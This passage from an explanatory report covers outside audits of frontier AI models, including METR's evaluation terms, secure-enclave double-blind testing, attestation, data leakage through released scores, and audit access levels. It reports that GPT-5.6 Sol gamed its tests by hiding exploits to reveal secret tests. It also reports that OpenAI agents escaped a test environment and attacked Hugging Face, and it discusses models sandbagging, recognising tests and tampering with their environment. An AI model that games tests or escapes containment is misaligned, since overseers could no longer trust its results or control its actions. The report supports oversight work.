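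The post includes illustrative excerpts from these contracts. One defines confidential information to include unreleased models, their outputs, and whatever the assessor creates or discovers by using them. An assessor therefore needs written permission to publish its own findings about an unreleased model. Another exempts results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available, so an assessor could repeat a test after the release and publish those results. It might not be able to repeat the part that relied on traces, because OpenAI doesn't release them.

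Sato, who works at METR, listed the redactions in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum. METR removed some longer reasoning-trace extracts, details and specific wording from the assurance checklist, and some context about an interim report it had given OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But the longer extracts and the exact assurances would have helped anyone who wanted to check METR's interpretation.

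### How the terms changed in 2026

METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. For Sol, OpenAI provided raw traces, a "railfree" version and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. For example, it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests.

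GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. It was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. An evaluator who missed the cheating could have overestimated the time horizon more than twentyfold.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. Both sides understood informally that the teams would check for confidential information rather than approve conclusions about safety, and METR made no changes that it considered problematic. Legally, though, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

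METR had earlier negotiated more freedom for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without their developers' knowledge. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw traces, and had no right to approve the public report. They could still redact or anonymise their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

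METR gained control over its conclusions, but a company could still have quit the study without readers finding out, as long as it left before approving the release of any of its information. METR admits that its need for good relationships influenced the study's design, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026 and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. These arrangements remain voluntary. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not give the UK's AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September, although it reportedly gave access to similar US organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out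 of pre-release testing.

### The 2024 enclave pilot

An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's API has to send its questions to the developer's computers. That is a problem if the questions are secret, as with the virology test. The developer could send the evaluator a copy of the model instead, but then it would risk losing the weights. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, tested a way around this with staff from Anthropic and AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a process that works like this:

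1. Each side keeps its secret asset on its own server and provides a fake version in the same format. Here Anthropic's asset was the model and AISI's was the test data.
2. A researcher uses the fakes to write the evaluation code, and submits it with rules for how it may use the real assets and who gets the results.
3. Both sides read the code, check that the enclave is genuine, and sign their approval.
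4. The real model and test data travel to the enclave through an encrypted channel, and the enclave runs the approved code.
5. The enclave sends the results to the agreed recipients, deletes what remains and shuts down.

The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and used an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection. GPT-2 stood in for a confidential model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for confidential test data.

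The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 96% of the time preparing and approving the computation, the part the researchers mainly wanted to measure. The researchers expect the hardware protection itself to slow computing by less than 5%.

The pilot remained small because the software wasn't yet ready to protect confidential assets. For example, the researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which would have mattered if the model had been Claude rather than GPT-2. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed its central goal of having two organisations protect assets that were actually confidential.

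### How a chip vouches for its software

Before sending anything to the enclave, each side needs to know what software is running there. The hardware identifies the software in a signed statement called an attestation. The chip maker builds unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip.

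As the enclave starts, it calculates a hash of each layer of its software, from the low-level startup code to the evaluation program. The signed report has roughly this form:

Sign(H(layer 1), …, H(layer n), r, K).

Here r is a random number from the person asking, and K is a new public key that the enclave created when it started. Suppose AISI wants to send its questions to such an enclave. AISI first checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, then checks that r is the number it just sent, because an attacker might replay an old report. It also compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. If everything matches, it encrypts the questions so that only an enclave with the private key matching K can read them.

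While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in memory with a temporary key, so a cloud employee who examined the memory would see only scrambled data.

A hash is useful only if somebody knows what software produced it. Ideally, outsiders can build the same software from public source code and get the same hash. But developers don't want to publish the code that runs their models. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) suggests letting developers black out parts of this code, while a program checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions. These functions might add or multiply tables of numbers, but none could send data out of the enclave. The evaluator would then know that the hidden code couldn't copy the test questions, without learning how the model works.

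### A real model on one chip

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced an evaluation of this kind with a model that was actually confidential. DeepMind ran Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller Google model, on one H100 GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unused questions from MLCommons, a group that creates AI benchmarks, about hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own questions about harmful content in a separate test. Google couldn't see the questions or the replies, and the evaluators couldn't see the weights.

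*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the method as a way to prevent contamination. Contracts had long required developers to keep outside testers' questions confidential, but a logging error could still put those questions into a later model's training data. An enclave makes such an accident much less likely.

This arrangement offers less protection against a developer that wants to cheat, as the 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues makes fairly clear. Removing all of Google's proprietary functions would have taken too much engineering work, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or restrict it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild one layer of the system to check its hash, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.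 The evaluators therefore had to trust Google on several points to be certain that it had not seen their questions.

The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations, partly to inform voluntary standards. The largest models are too big for a single chip, so evaluators would need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them.

### What an enclave can't prevent

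Enclaves have had hardware flaws. The 2024 paper by Trask and colleagues mentions attacks that read data left in a processor's internal buffers, deliberately caused hardware faults, or inferred secrets from side effects such as timing. Clusters could leak more through side effects, because the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model even if the messages are encrypted. An enclave also fails if the chip maker's keys leak, or if the chip maker and the cloud provider collude against the user. Attestation also can't correct a bug in software that everybody approved.

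*Double Blind Evals* suggests that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop immediately. This seems optimistic, because the paper also explains that the enclave calculates the hashes as the software loads, and that someone who logged in later could change the code after the signed hash had gone out. Stopping a model that does the same would require a separate check during the test.

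Even perfect hardware can't protect information that the approved code releases. Suppose an auditor tests the booking assistant on real customers' conversations, and the enclave releases 100 scores from 0.0% to 100.0%. Each score has 1,001 possible values, so together they can carry at most

100 × log₂(1,001) ≈ 997 bits.

This is very little compared with the size of a model. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits, so stealing it through the scores would take about 128 million audits. But it is enough to leak customers' secrets. A dishonest program could hide three digits in each score, for example by releasing 45.3% to mean 453. Six scores could carry a 16-digit card number, and all 100 could carry 18 card numbers. Both sides read the code before approving it, so they should notice such a trick, but that is harder if the code is long or partly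 hidden.

Releasing transcripts would remove even this limit. At about 15.6 bits per token, a 2,000-token conversation can carry about 31,000 bits. The transcript includes the woman's allergy, her antidepressant and everything else she wrote, so no trick is needed to extract them. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's replies. This exposed no customer because the questions came from a benchmark, but the same arrangement with real conversations would have given AVERI personal data.

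Accurate scores can also expose someone if an auditor compares two of them. If 12 of 1,000 traces mention an antidepressant, and only 11 do after the auditor removes one diner's trace, then her trace mentioned it. The developer could refuse to run tests on nearly identical groups, round the results or add noise. It should also count the information released across all of an auditor's tests, because ten sets of 100 scores can reveal ten times as much as one set.

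Limiting results to scores also limits what the auditor can learn. If METR had received only the monitor's findings on GPT-5, it would have learned that 789 runs contained no clear sandbagging, but not that GPT-5 sometimes recognised the test, which people found by reading traces.

### Whether customers get the model that the auditor tested

An enclave can prove what ran during an audit, but not what the developer later runs for its customers. Even for the audit, the attestation alone covers only the software, because the weights are loaded afterwards as data. To identify the model, the approved code would have to calculate a hash of the weights and release it with the scores. To show that customers get the same model, the developer would then have to run its public service in enclaves that report the same hash.

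Some companies already offer part of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its standing instructions. Including the instructions is useful because the booking assistant's developer could add a line telling it to favour "preferred partners" without changing the weights. Tools and safety filters outside the model can also change its behaviour.

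Hashes would be hard to keep matched for a service that changes every week. Even a harmless change to how the developer stores the weights would produce a new hash, which wouldn't show whether the change mattered. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that the findings lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Automated monitoring of the public service would look for such changes between full audits. Without such a check, an audit describes only the version the developer provided, even if the audit used an enclave.

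### How much access an audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Higher levels require auditors to have more access. Level 1 corresponds to current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper sets it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

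In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR had unusually good access to reasoning traces, but its conclusions still depended partly on OpenAI's assurances. To verify those assurances, METR would have needed to check OpenAI's training records rather than more traces.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what deeper access to a model adds to an audit. They trained small programs, called probes, to perform three audit tasks, and varied how many of the model's layers a probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large the probe was.

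| Task | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes |
| Detect a developer that reports the model's response to a different question | chance level with only the model's decision, clearly better with internal values | helps up to about 100 queries per model |
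| Detect lies by a language model | first visible layer adds 0.13, each further layer 0.01 or less | adds 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |

The figures in the last row are changes in AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random lie a higher suspicion score than a random honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers, 0.92 with one layer and only 100 transcripts, and 0.98 with one layer and 3,000 transcripts.

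These results matter for privacy because an auditor who can see one internal layer may need far fewer conversations. Activations can also reveal a user's text, but these probes used an average over all the tokens in a reply, compressed to 256 numbers per layer. SipIt, the algorithm that recovered whole prompts, needs a separate activation for every position. Sharing only the compressed average would probably expose much less, though someone should test that before treating it as safe.

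The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies, with their average score under full access and the most data falling from 0.99 on the kind they had trained on to 0.67 on others. Deeper access sometimes made this worse, possibly because the probes learned details specific to the training examples. The first two tasks used only small, artificial classifiers. So the study doesn't support a fixed rule, such as requiring developers to give every auditor one layer. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could instead negotiate, with more data or computing power making up for less access. But in the second task, no amount of data helped a probe that saw only the model's decisions, so a company could not compensate for withholding everything else.

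*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems in high-risk fields such as aviation and nuclear security. Public bodies tended to be more involved when the information was sensitive, the potential harm was high and claims were expensive to verify. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of AI models, which require deeper access, and that private firms do most black-box tests under public supervision. It estimates that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of staff for this. The arrangement would also concentrate sensitive information in fewer places, which limits the number of people who might leak it but makes each leak potentially worse.

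### Remote access, on-site rooms and enclaves

An auditor can work through a remote connection, in a room at the developer's offices, or through a secure enclave. Each method can in principle support several levels of access.

| | Remote interface | On-site room | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | answers, plus traces if the developer allows it | potentially activations, records and interviews with staff | potentially weights and activations, but only approved code sees them |
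| Main cost | little beyond ordinary model use | travel and staff time on both sides | engineering, code review and legal agreements |
| What the auditor can take away | anything the interface returns | notes and memories | only the agreed results |
| What the developer can see | the auditor's questions, unless it keeps no logs | what the auditor asks for | the approved code, but not the secret questions |

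The terms agreed for an audit can limit it more than its location does. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. Working on site could have given them very deep access, but according to Goyal and colleagues, they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report.

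A remote interface is easiest for a broad test like METR's, where evaluators change their methods as they learn more. Enclaves suit tests that both sides can specify in advance, such as a fixed set of secret questions. An on-site room would be better for an investigator who finds one strange trace and wants to look through related records, because in an enclave every new question may need another round of approval. However, the investigator will remember whatever personal data she reads in the room.

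### Security objections and auditors' replies

Developers worry that auditors will leak what they see. METR (2026) describes its precautions, which include six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits the damage that a careless conversation or a disloyal employee could do. These precautions rely on METR's discipline, though, and a new auditor would need time to earn the same trust.

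Outside tests can also put other people's systems at risk. OpenAI has described incidents in which misconfigured environments for third-party cyber tests let models reach the public internet. These incidents are a good reason to set security standards for auditors, but a weaker reason to exclude them, since developers have made similar mistakes. For example, the attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment.

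Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because even an honest auditor can't forget a training method she has read about. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. For the most sensitive material, it suggests showing documents to only part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive agreement, or having an AI summarise what a company can't share directly. The last option needs care, because the summaries that Panfilov and colleagues compared with recovered traces sometimes hid how a model had reached its answer, and an auditor who saw only a summary would have trouble noticing.

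Users have their own objection, which neither side necessarily represents. A confidentiality agreement between OpenAI and METR protects OpenAI, and the enclave pilots protected a model and a set of questions. None of these cases involved customers' conversations. The closest example in the 2026 paper by Trask and colleagues is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI on patients' data without the data leaving the institution that holds it.

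The booking assistant's developer could combine these methods. An enclave could run an approved monitor over a million stored traces and release only the number of suspicious payments. If the monitor flagged 200 traces, an auditor could read them on site, with names and card numbers replaced by consistent labels, along with 100 random traces that the monitor had passed. The random sample would give her some chance of noticing a problem nobody had thought to look for, as METR's staff did with GPT-5. She would read 300 traces, or 0.03% of the total, so no person would read most customers' traces. The trace of the woman with the peanut allergy might still be among the 300, and her antidepressant would have to stay visible for the auditor to judge whether it had influenced the choice of restaurant.
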